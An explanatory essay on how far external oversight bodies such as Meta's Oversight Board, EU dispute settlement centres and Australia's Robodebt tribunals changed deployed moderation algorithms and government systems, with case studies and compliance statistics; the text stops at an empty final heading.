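# Can external oversight bodies change how deployed algorithms behave?

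## What counts as changing an algorithm

An external oversight body is a group outside a company's management that judges the company's systems or decisions, regardless of who appoints or pays it. Social media companies have set up several of these bodies to review deployed algorithms, meaning automated systems in live use, such as those that remove posts, rank a feed, deliver advertisements or answer users. Courts, regulators and outside testers also judge deployed algorithms, with different powers and often better access.

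Companies create three main kinds of oversight bodies. An oversight board rules on disputed decisions and usually publishes its reasons. An advisory council gives non-binding advice to the company or public agency that appoints it. A user jury is a group of ordinary users who decide cases or rate content, and the platform often picks them at random or by eligibility rules.

The best-known oversight board belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law professor plays instrumental role*, the constitutional lawyer Noah Feldman pitched the idea to the company in January 2018. That November its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised an independent body to hear appeals. Fox Business, in *Facebook says it will create independent body to monitor offensive content*, quoted him as saying he had come to believe that Facebook should not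 make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone.

Facebook probably had other motives too. In *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), the legal scholar Kate Klonick drew on months inside the team that designed the Board. She allowed for goodwill, but also for public relations, the usefulness of a scapegoat for unpopular decisions, and a wish to show good faith to regulators in Europe and the United States. These motives rested on an economic interest, since users who distrust a platform may leave it and advertisers pay to reach users. Different motives call for different designs. A company that mainly wants somebody else to take the blame for hard decisions needs a body that rules on famous posts, but doesn't need to give it power over its software.

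A council gives the company outside expertise, but the company still makes the decision. A jury provides many judgements from people who may know the slang or the local politics better than the company's staff do.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, who each serve at most three three-year terms. In April 2026 the Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* listed 20 people, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights. Most come from law, human rights work or journalism, and hardly any from a field close to machine learning. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. According to Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the funding commitment runs through 2028. Meta cannot dismiss members, and since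 2023 it has had no part in choosing new ones.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a user who disagrees with Meta about a post must first exhaust the company's own appeals, and then has 15 days to appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself. A committee of members picks the cases, a panel of five decides each one, and the full Board reviews the draft. The target is 90 days from the announcement of the case. Meta must then carry out the ruling within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. This is a binding ruling, a decision on a particular post or account that the company has committed itself to carry out. If identical content in a parallel context remains on the platform, Meta judges whether it has the technical and operational capacity to treat that content the same way.

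The panel can also make recommendations about Meta's rules or systems. Meta may decline them, but it must answer them publicly within 60 days. It had answered 326 by December 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

The charter gives the Board a closed list of powers. The Board can instruct Meta to allow or remove content, and to uphold or reverse a designation, such as the finding that a picture is violent enough to need a warning screen. It cannot instruct Meta to retrain a model, change a threshold or reorder a feed, so it can influence these only through advice.

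### Four things a decision can change

An oversight body's decision can change any of four things: the outcome for one item, a written rule, the means of enforcing that rule, or the objective engineers build the system to meet. A company can truthfully report a change in one while the other three stay the same.

The simplest outcome is a decision about one post, which goes back up or comes down. A change to a written rule alters the text that users and moderators read. In 2025, for example, Meta's Oversight Board asked the company to delete the term "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. Many other requests about wording appear in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table that the company updated in June 2026.

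Between the rule and the removed post stands the enforcement machinery. Much of it consists of classifiers, trained models that score an item for how likely it is to belong to a category such as hate speech. On the account in the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), these models now determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a human reviewer. Engineers can change the machinery at several points:

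- **Training data.** The Board asked Meta to audit the examples behind its hateful conduct enforcement and to add hateful uses of emojis in all languages. In April 2026 Meta agreed to do so in full.
- **Thresholds.** A threshold is the score above which the system acts. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 Meta lowered its thresholds, and The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* relates the Board's finding: the system missed less violating content and wrongly removed more innocent content. Weeks later Meta had still not restored the old settings.
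- **Matching banks.** A matching bank is a store of known images or videos, and the system acts automatically on any new upload that matches an entry. One wrong entry therefore repeats the same mistake on every copy. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes such a case, a Colombian cartoon about police brutality that had ended up in a bank.
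- **Routing.** The Board asked Meta to send decisions to take down whole pages to in-house reviewers first, and Meta agreed in part in January 2026. The component involved is a "ranking algorithm" in Meta's vocabulary, but it orders a queue of work for reviewers and has nothing to do with what users see.

A ranking system selects and orders the items in each user's feed. Its engineers give it an objective, which is a quantity to maximize, such as expected clicks or comments. Chatbot developers do the same when they train a chatbot to earn high ratings. Changing the objective affects everything the system puts out, including the large amount of material that breaks no rule and that nobody will appeal.

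Zuckerberg's November 2018 announcement also included a change to ranking. According to CDRinfo's *Facebook to Establish Independent Governance Team to Decide On Content Appeals*, he said that people engage more with posts the closer they come to breaking the rules, and that Facebook would show such "borderline" posts to fewer people. Facebook made that decision itself, and it kept control over how widely posts are distributed when it gave the new Board power over whether they stay up.

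### Why one restored post leaves the classifier as it was

To build a classifier, a platform trains a model on examples of posts that do and do not break its rules. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* distinguishes this process from older tools that only looked for duplicates.

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a day, and 10,000 of them break the rules. At one threshold, the system removes 8,000 of those 10,000, plus 2,000 posts that don't break the rules. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, which is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed, which is also 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. A stricter threshold requires a higher score before the system removes a post. If the system then removes 6,000 rule-breaking posts and 500 others, precision rises to about 92% and recall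 drops to 60%.

| Setting (invented figures) | Rule-breaking posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Stricter threshold | 6,000 | 500 | about 92% | 60% |
| Original threshold, narrower rule, same classifier | 7,200 | 2,800 | 72% | 80% |
| Retrained classifier | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The stricter setting wrongly removes 1,500 fewer posts but leaves up 2,000 more that break the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm, and that may well differ between nudity and death threats. Accuracy doesn't help with this choice, since a system that removed nothing would classify 99% of the posts correctly.

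Suppose one of the 2,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeals and wins. The post is restored, but the classifier still gives similar posts the same score and the removal threshold hasn't changed, so the next day's million posts will be moderated with the same 80% precision and 80% recall. The Board also decides too few cases to correct many errors this way. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), puts its output since launch at somewhat over 200 decisions. Restoring 200 posts would leave 1,800 of that one day's wrongful removals in place.

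A new rule can even make the figures worse if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the company changes its published policy to allow 1,000 of the 10,000 forbidden posts, perhaps satirical ones. If the classifier still removes 80% of the original 10,000, it now removes 7,200 posts that break the rule and 2,800 that do not, and precision falls to 72%. Better training data would help more here than a new threshold, because it can raise both precision and recall, as in the last row of the table.

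Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that the decisions that matter are made upstream of any individual case, and that lawmakers should focus on those decisions instead of multiplying appeals. A reviewer of her article in Jotwell, a journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, was harsher about Meta's Oversight Board, writing that it may fix a few removals but has little or no effect on how the whole system works. The Board, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that its cases examine the design and function of Meta's automated systems and how to improve them. These positions are partly compatible, because a case can give a board the occasion to examine a classifier even though its ruling is binding only for the post. They still differ on a factual question, which is whether the advice issued with a ruling changes Meta's systems.

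### From a judgement to a lasting change

For an external oversight body to change how a deployed algorithm behaves, six steps must all succeed: information, judgement, acceptance, engineering, verification and persistence.

The body first needs information about the system. Under its bylaws, the Board automatically receives the post, some facts about its author, the history of the case and Meta's reasons. Meta does not have to provide thresholds or error rates. The Board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it determines that the information is not reasonably required, that providing it is not technically feasible, or that legal, privacy or safety concerns prevent it.

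The next requirement is a judgement precise enough for someone to act on. The request about emojis specified which data to audit and which examples to add. It is much harder to tell whether Meta has carried out another recommendation, to invest in stronger tools for detecting AI-generated content.

The company decides whether to accept a recommendation, and acceptance is only a promise until engineers have built something. Meta sorts its responses to recommendations into five categories, which range from full implementation to no further action and include "assessing feasibility". In August 2025 it responded to a request for a system that would detect sudden "spikes" in wrongful removals involving banned symbols. Ten months later, its table still listed the idea as under assessment.

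A change is a verified implementation if the overseer has seen evidence that the company made it. For example, when the Board asked that moderators see every image in a multi-image post before ruling on it, it said it wanted internal documents showing the changed interface as proof. Meta's label "complete" is weaker, because the company applies it to partial as well as full implementation.

Finally, the change has to persist. When a platform replaces a classifier, corrections made to the old one may be lost. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by four of the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), responds to Meta's plan to bring more advanced AI models into moderation. Switching models in this way could improve on earlier corrections or undo them, and nobody can tell which without measuring again.

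Information and acceptance both depend on whether the company has to answer to the body. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these have to be present. A forum that cannot ask questions has to rely on whatever facts the actor chose to release, and an actor that faces no possible consequences can explain its conduct without changing it.

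Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences be possible, but they need not be formal penalties and may come from a third party. An ombudsman typically cannot enforce anything, for example, but parliament can take up the ombudsman's findings and put pressure on a minister. Publishing information does not count as accountability on this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. Bovens classes consultation before a decision as participation rather than accountability.

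By this standard, Meta is accountable to the Board for individual posts, because it must explain its decision and then obey the Board's. It is less accountable for a classifier, where it has to reply to the Board but only the press, users or regulators can impose consequences if it refuses. An advisory council that comments on a product before launch is only being consulted, however good its advice. Bodies can still have influence without this kind of accountability. A company may adopt a council's suggestion the next day, and a user jury's votes can feed directly into a system without anyone explaining anything.

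### Grades of evidence

The evidence for claims that an oversight body changed an algorithm varies widely in strength. Suppose a board had recommended the stricter threshold in the invented example.

A change is announced, the weakest grade, when the company says that it has raised the threshold. It is documented when the board or another outsider has seen the configuration, the code or internal records. It is measured when someone has counted results before and after and found, for example, that wrongful removals fell from 2,000 to 500 per million posts. A documented change is not necessarily a measured one, because a new setting can turn out to do very little.

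The strongest grade is attributing an improvement to the body through comparisons, which involves two causal questions. The first is whether the new threshold produced the improvement, since a better model might have shipped in the same month or the news might have calmed down. The company could find out by randomly assigning some users to the old setting, or an outsider could compare languages in which the change came earlier and later. The second question is whether the board caused the company to adopt the new threshold. Even a perfect experiment on users cannot answer that, because the company might have raised the threshold anyway to cut costs or satisfy a regulator. Useful comparisons for this question are with similar rules on which the board made no recommendation, or with the company's plans from before the recommendation.

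The category "work Meta already does" in Meta's table shows this problem clearly. Meta gave that answer in May 2026, when the Board asked it to stop depending on outside partners' signals to find dangerous misinformation in a crisis. If the answer is correct, the practice exists, but the Board did not cause it.

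## Rulings on single posts and accounts

The Oversight Board hears appeals from users and referrals from Meta, and it gives general opinions on policies when Meta asks for them. Only appeals and referrals lead to binding rulings, according to Meta's *Q4 2022 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2023).

A dispute over a deepfake in Scotland reached the Oversight Board through a user's appeal. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fabricated video of a Labour councillor saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor and one other person reported the post, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Both appealed to Meta, and again no human reviewed it. The other person then appealed to the Board. When the Board raised the case with Meta, the company reconsidered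 and decided that the video could stay up without a label. In September 2026, ten months after the video appeared, a majority of the Board held that it was hate speech against refugees and ordered Meta to remove it.

Very few appeals lead to a published decision. In 2022, the Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals, according to its annual report, and published about a dozen case decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It has since added two quicker formats, described in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reverses its decision after the Board has picked the case, and expedited decisions cover emergencies and can take as little as 48 hours. Even with these, the Board has issued only a little over 200 decisions since 2020.

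The Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026). Because these cases are not a random sample, the share in which the Board overturns Meta is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong in general.

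A ruling can apply only to the post itself and to identical content in a parallel context. A ruling on the Scottish video would not cover a news report that showed the video to debunk it, because the context would be different. It also would not cover a new fake of a different councillor, even if the invented words were the same, because the content would not be identical.

### The Colombian police cartoon

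One case from 2022 concerned an error in the system Meta uses to find identical copies of an image. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer nevertheless added it to a matching bank meant for criminal organizations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image went into such a bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

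Meta's software turns each banked image into a hash, a string of data that identifies the image, and looks for matches elsewhere. Engineers can set a bank to check only new uploads or to search old posts as well. In January 2022, the software matched the Colombian user's 16-month-old post and removed it. The post had three views and nobody had reported it. After the user appealed, Meta kept the post down but changed the reason from support for a dangerous organization to incitement to violence.

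The software also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. Meta already had software to detect banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team around the time of the removals. A month later, nobody had removed the cartoon from the bank.

Those 210 successful appeals are good evidence that correct rulings on individual cases don't necessarily fix the system behind them. Users who won had nothing left to appeal, so only the five who lost, including the Colombian user, could bring the case to the Board. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the Board might never have heard of the cartoon.

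After the Board selected the case but before it ruled, Meta restored the post, removed the image from the bank, and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties attached to them. When the Board announced its decision in September 2022, Meta replied that it had already reinstated the post and would take no further action on it. The Board's selection of the case had already led Meta to correct the entry, so there was nothing left for the binding ruling to change.

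The number of posts that the entry took down remains secret. Meta gave the Board a figure but barred it from publishing the number, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of Meta's matching systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, knew even less. In its comment to the Board on the case, it could only infer that the bank was probably an in-house database, and could not tell whether the bank included hashes that technology companies share with one another to catch terrorist material (CDT 2022).

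The more lasting result concerns the alerts. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023, the company described several tools:

- **Spike detection** looks for unusual numbers of appeals across most banks and notifies staff, who remove wrong entries and can move the image to an "ignore" bank so that it stays safe from later removals.
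- **An "appeals circuit breaker"** pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals, provided that the ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones is high enough. Staff then review the entry while it is out of action.
- **A "hygiene sweep"**, then in early testing, uses appeals to find patterns in the causes of mistaken removals.

In the Colombia case, removals continued until a person acted on the alert. The circuit breaker would stop removals before the review, so a slow review would do less harm. Because 98% of appeals succeeded, the cartoon would presumably have triggered the breaker within the first few appeals.

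How much the Board contributed to this is less clear. Some teams already had these features, and Meta expected more teams to adopt the breaker, partly because of the Board's recommendation. The Board probably did more to spread the tools than to bring about their invention. Meta also declined to publish error rates for its banks by policy area, which would have shown whether wrong entries had become rarer. It said that such figures could confuse people without context.

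Mistaken removals on a larger scale still happen. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing content related to an American protest movement and Brazil's election. The Oversight Board's co-chairs (2026) responded with a public statement, which is much faster than a ruling but does not bind Meta.

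### Why this case reached the machinery

The fault in the cartoon case was unusually easy to correct because it was in a single entry, and deleting that entry protected every copy of the image. A classifier has no such entry to delete. The Scottish ruling depended on whether one sentence accused refugees as a group or mocked a politician's supposed opinions, and the Board's members disagreed about it. At most, the ruling gives engineers one more training example with a contested label.

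Meta also agreed that it had made a mistake, and its own appeals data showed how often. The Board had chosen the case partly to study matching technology. It put 26 questions to Meta, received full answers to 24, and had a briefing on how the banks work. All this gave the Board more to work with than most disputes about a post do. But one of the two partial answers concerned accuracy and error rates, so the Board still could not measure the system it was trying to improve.

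### The first ruling on a banned account

Losing an account usually harms a user more than losing a post. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell wrote that Meta disables billions of accounts every year. Many of these bans are legitimate, he wrote, but many are inexplicable to the people affected. The Board considered Donald Trump's suspension in 2021 but did not review a permanent ban until 4 June 2026, in a pilot case that Meta referred to the Board.

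The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed them only after she had complained to employees she knew, and even then it took a second complaint before the company found the threats and banned the account. The Board upheld the ban. It criticized almost everything around it:

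- Meta's public explanations contradicted each other. One page set a 30-day restriction on posting after five violations, and another set it after ten.
- Instagram had no temporary suspensions. Short of a ban, Meta could only stop a user from broadcasting live, which users with fewer than 1,000 followers cannot do anyway. It had restricted this account ten times without effect.
- Reviewers had no clear framework for deciding when a danger was "egregious" enough to justify a ban after a single violation.
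- Appeals needed to let users explain themselves in writing, with human review for borderline cases. Running the same facts through the same automated process again, the Board noted, is not an effective appeal.

The Board also wanted Meta to tell users what part automation played in a penalty and to publish how many accounts it bans under each rule. Some members asked whether the platform's design rewards provocateurs with a large audience. That question concerns the ranking system's objective, which a ruling on an account cannot change.

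Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued all of this as principles and criticisms rather than as formal recommendations that Meta must answer. Meta still promised an update after reviewing what it called the Board's recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

The choice of case also limited what the Board could learn. It received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted. Some said their appeals had failed within moments, and many believed that no human had been involved at any stage. But in the case Meta referred, its staff had examined the account and reached a decision that was easy to defend. A wrongful automated ban would have been a better test of Meta's enforcement system, but users cannot yet appeal bans to the Board, so Meta decides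 which ones it sees. The next account case, which the Board announced on 2 December 2026 and which concerns a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders, has the same limitation. A human reviewer made the decision, the user did not appeal, and Meta referred the case.

### Many more cases, without binding force

Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with platforms to certified private bodies. The platforms pay most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but they need not follow the decisions. The best-known of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

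Its caseload is far larger than the Board's. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, and more than 65,000 since November 2024. Where staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 74% of the time, up from 59% in the previous report. Many more of the disputes were about scams, an area in which early decisions had gone against the platforms 80% of the time, so the rise does not necessarily mean that platforms got worse.

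The phrase "where staff could see the content" matters a great deal. If a platform does not send the disputed material within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, breaks the decisions down as follows:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, content not supplied | 7,378 | 72% |
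| Against the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of the time, counting defaults, but a default decision contains no judgement about the content. Banned users fared worst. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Nobody has a complete count of how often platforms follow the decisions. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the decisions against it that it had responded to, around 100 cases. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only "a handful" of decisions that a platform had implemented, out of more than 1,000 on disputes from three civil society groups. About two-thirds of those decisions had gone against the platforms.

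User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, asks platforms about this systematically. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, found that the final treatment of the content matched User Rights' decision in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights sided with the platform and those in which the platform gave way early. Counting only cases in which complainants got what they wanted, the rates were 69% at TikTok and under 7% at Meta. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in wider use of the system, but the gap between platforms is too large for that to explain. The same law covers TikTok and Meta, so the results evidently depend heavily on whether a company chooses to cooperate.

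This many disputes could in principle reveal faults that would not show up in a few prominent cases. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, most of them in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants and other minorities and that platforms had left up. The centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the disputes it could review. Because digiQ chose the posts, this figure doesn't estimate the general error rate, but engineers can use a cluster of missed posts in one language to decide where to look for faults. The centre leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions, though it has passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such patterns to adjust the thresholds of automated systems, but they don't name a platform that has done so.

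Platforms handle even more appeals themselves. According to the European Commission, users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions internally under the Act, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, about 50 million. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. If a large number of corrected cases were enough to repair a classifier, platforms' own reversals would have supplied plenty without any outside body.

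### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder test, because the reviewers had legal authority over each case and correctly identified the general fault. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the system took annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year.

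Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. They would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight of unemployment, even though they had truthfully reported no income. The government demanded repayment unless people could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

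People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had long sat on such tribunals, ruled in five cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. His reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The department dealt with the individual debts but kept using the method for more than two years afterwards.

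The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how this was possible in its 2023 report. A decision at the tribunal's first level settled only the case in hand, and the tribunal did not publish it, so other people with the same kind of debt, and their lawyers, had no ordinary way to find out about it. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which publishes its decisions, but it did not. An appeal would have openly tested whether averaging was legal. The government had also heard Carney's reasoning before, since lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the plan did not fit the legislation. The commission recommended publishing first-level decisions that raise important legal points, and reviving a council that had once monitored the system of administrative review.

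The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

Defenders of case review reply that a well-chosen case exposes a general fault. The Oversight Board gives the same reason for taking up cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake, and the cartoon case supports it. But Carney's cases exposed the fault in Robodebt at least as clearly and did not have the same effect. This is partly because the Board's rulings are public and his were not. The more important reason is probably that the Australian government had more to lose by giving way. It had already counted the expected repayments as savings in its budget, while Meta gained nothing from banning a cartoon and could delete the entry at once.

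## Recommendations the company must answer

Any wider effect the Oversight Board has on Meta's automated systems comes mainly through its non-binding recommendations. Both Meta and the Board have used Meta's public answers to calculate how often the company does what the Board asks. Their results range from about a third to four-fifths, mostly because they count different things.

### How Meta and the Board keep score

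Meta sorts its answers into five categories. "Implementing fully" means it agrees with the recommendation and has carried it out or will. "Implementing in part" means it agrees with the overall aim and has done or will do related work, though that work may differ a good deal from what the Board asked for. "Assessing feasibility" means Meta promises only a later update. "Work Meta already does" means the company considers the request already met, and "no further action" is a refusal. A separate label gives the status of the work as "in progress," "complete," or "no further updates."

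Meta decides for itself when a recommendation is complete. The Board now usually states what evidence would satisfy each recommendation, but Meta sometimes closes one without providing that evidence. The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 contains several examples, two of which concern the Meta Content Library, a database of public posts that replaced an older research tool called CrowdTangle. The Board asked Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users within three weeks of their applying, and to provide a list of those users and figures showing that at least 75% were admitted on time. Meta declined to share the list on privacy grounds, pointed to its new application portal, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board also wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the new tool. Meta cited its log of software updates and marked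 that recommendation complete too.

For its first year, the Board only noted whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation. In July 2021 it set up an implementation committee and hired a data team to check what happened afterwards. In early 2024, team members Shiffman, Miller and colleagues described their method, which uses two separate ratings, in *Burden of Proof*. As Board employees, they have an interest in showing that it has influence, but their method gives Meta, and so the Board, a lower score than either organization's headlines suggest.

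One of the Oversight Board's ratings is for Meta's answer, which is "comprehensive" if it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timeline and commits Meta to a concrete action. An answer that does two of these is "somewhat comprehensive", and one that does fewer is "not comprehensive". Of Meta's first answers, 53% were rated "somewhat comprehensive" because they had no timeline. Even a refusal can be rated "comprehensive", as when Meta declined to publish a list of the people and organizations it classes as dangerous.

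The other rating is for what Meta did. The Board counts a recommendation as fully or partly implemented only if Meta has published or supplied information that confirms it. The table compares the team's figures for December 2023 with those in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which run to August 2025.

| Status in the Board's records | December 2023, share of 242 | August 2025, number | August 2025, share of 317 |
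|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with proof | 17% | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with proof | 10% | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 33% | 89 | 28% |
| Reported as done or as existing work, without proof | 19% | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 5% | 12 | 4% |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 15% | 60 | 19% |
| Awaiting an answer, or not listed | 1% | 2 | 1% |

"Reframed" means Meta answered a different question from the one the Board asked. In 2021, for example, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Meta promised to say more about its work against COVID misinformation. Shiffman and colleagues partly blamed the Board, which had bundled several requests together without saying what would count as success. The Board now asks for one change at a time, says how it will judge success, and offers to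 explain what it means. Shiffman and colleagues reported that Meta's answers had become more relevant as a result. That improvement may not have lasted, because the number of recommendations Meta had omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26 between the Board's annual reports for 2023 and 2024.

### What the headline percentages include

By August 2025, Meta had provided proof that it had fully carried out 60 recommendations (19% of the total) and partly carried out another 47, bringing the count to 107 (34%). Meta said it had done, or had already been doing, 47 more, which raises the count to 154 (49%). It reported progress on another 89, for a total of 243 (77%).

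The Oversight Board used the widest of these definitions in the headline of its annual report, which put the share of its recommendations that were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does" at 74%. Under that definition, the figure should match the 77% in the table. The Board did not explain the difference, which may come from counting on different dates.

The description changed a few months later, when the Oversight Board wrote in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. But the Board's own table shows that Meta had finished fewer than half by August 2025, even if everything it reported without proof was true. The 75% almost certainly includes work in progress, as the 74% did.

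Meta's own figure is the most favorable. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. But exploring feasibility doesn't commit Meta to changing anything, and the Board's table contains 12 recommendations that Meta assessed for feasibility and then refused.

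Meta's public table lists answers to 24 more recommendations between January and 7 August 2026, which brings the total to about 350. Meta accepted four of the 24 in full and 11 in part. It was assessing three, described four as existing work and refused two. By the definition behind its 80% figure, Meta would score 75% for 2026 so far. By August it had fully accepted and completed only one of the 24, a recommendation to keep or replace a feature it had built years earlier. But most of the others were only a few months old, so a low completion rate doesn't mean much yet.

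The stricter figures do show progress. A recommendation is closed once Meta has finished with it or refused it. The Board had verified 41% of closed recommendations in December 2023 and, by the same calculation, 47% in August 2025. The share that Meta said it had carried out but gave no proof for fell from 29% to 21%.

Counting only closed recommendations can overstate Meta's compliance, because difficult requests may stay open for years, but it would be unfair to count every open recommendation as a failure. The Board first asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram in January 2021. Meta still had not done so nearly three years later, but by early 2025 it had unified the rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

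### Written rules change more easily than enforcement

The Board divides its recommendations into three types: policy (the published rules), enforcement (how Meta applies the rules, through software or human reviewers) and transparency (what Meta tells the public). According to Shiffman and colleagues, 51% of the changes the Board had verified by December 2023 concerned policy, 29% enforcement and 20% transparency. Among the recommendations still in progress, 47% concerned enforcement, 28% policy and 25% transparency.

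These percentages are not success rates, because the Board did not issue equal numbers of each type, but combining them with the overall counts gives a rough comparison. Meta had delivered about 33 policy changes with proof and was working on about 22 more. It had delivered about 19 enforcement changes with proof and was working on about 38 more. Of the requests it had either delivered or was working on, Meta had therefore finished roughly 60% for policy but only about a third for enforcement. Even 19 is too high a count of changes to algorithms, because the enforcement category also covers appeals and the notices that users receive when Meta removes a post.

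Enforcement changes take longer than policy changes, partly because they require more engineering. Meta can change a written rule by publishing new text, but a change to a classifier has to fit into the schedules of several teams whose systems depend on one another. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta classed nine of 30 enforcement recommendations as long-term work, compared with three of 43 policy recommendations.

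Enforcement changes are also harder to prove. When the Board asked Meta to explain how it enforces its lists of slurs in different markets, Meta published an explanation, which was itself proof of compliance. To confirm that Meta has retrained a model, the Board needs internal documents or error rates, which Meta may be reluctant to share or may not have in a useful form. In the Wampum Belt case, about Indigenous art, Meta supplied a general accuracy figure instead of the specific one the Board had requested. Some of the changes Meta reported without proof are therefore probably real, and the verified figures understate its work on enforcement by an unknown amount.

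There is much less evidence about effects on users than about implementation. Meta lists twelve assessments of what the Board's recommendations achieved, mostly based on its internal data. Only a few concern decisions made by software, and none concerns the order of posts in people's feeds.

Several other recommendations changed what happens after the system finds a violation. Since early 2025, for example, people who break one of the less serious rules for the first time can take a short lesson to avoid a penalty. According to the Oversight Board, nearly 3 million people started the lesson over three months, and more than 80% of them finished it. This benefits those users, but a classifier that wrongly flagged their posts would keep doing so.

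Labels on AI-generated content come closer to a change in the system's output. Meta introduced them in May 2024 after a Board recommendation. Over 29 days that October, people viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Anyone can confirm that Meta introduced the labels, because they are publicly visible. But the figures don't show how much AI-generated content went unlabelled or how many labels were wrong.

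### Breast cancer posts

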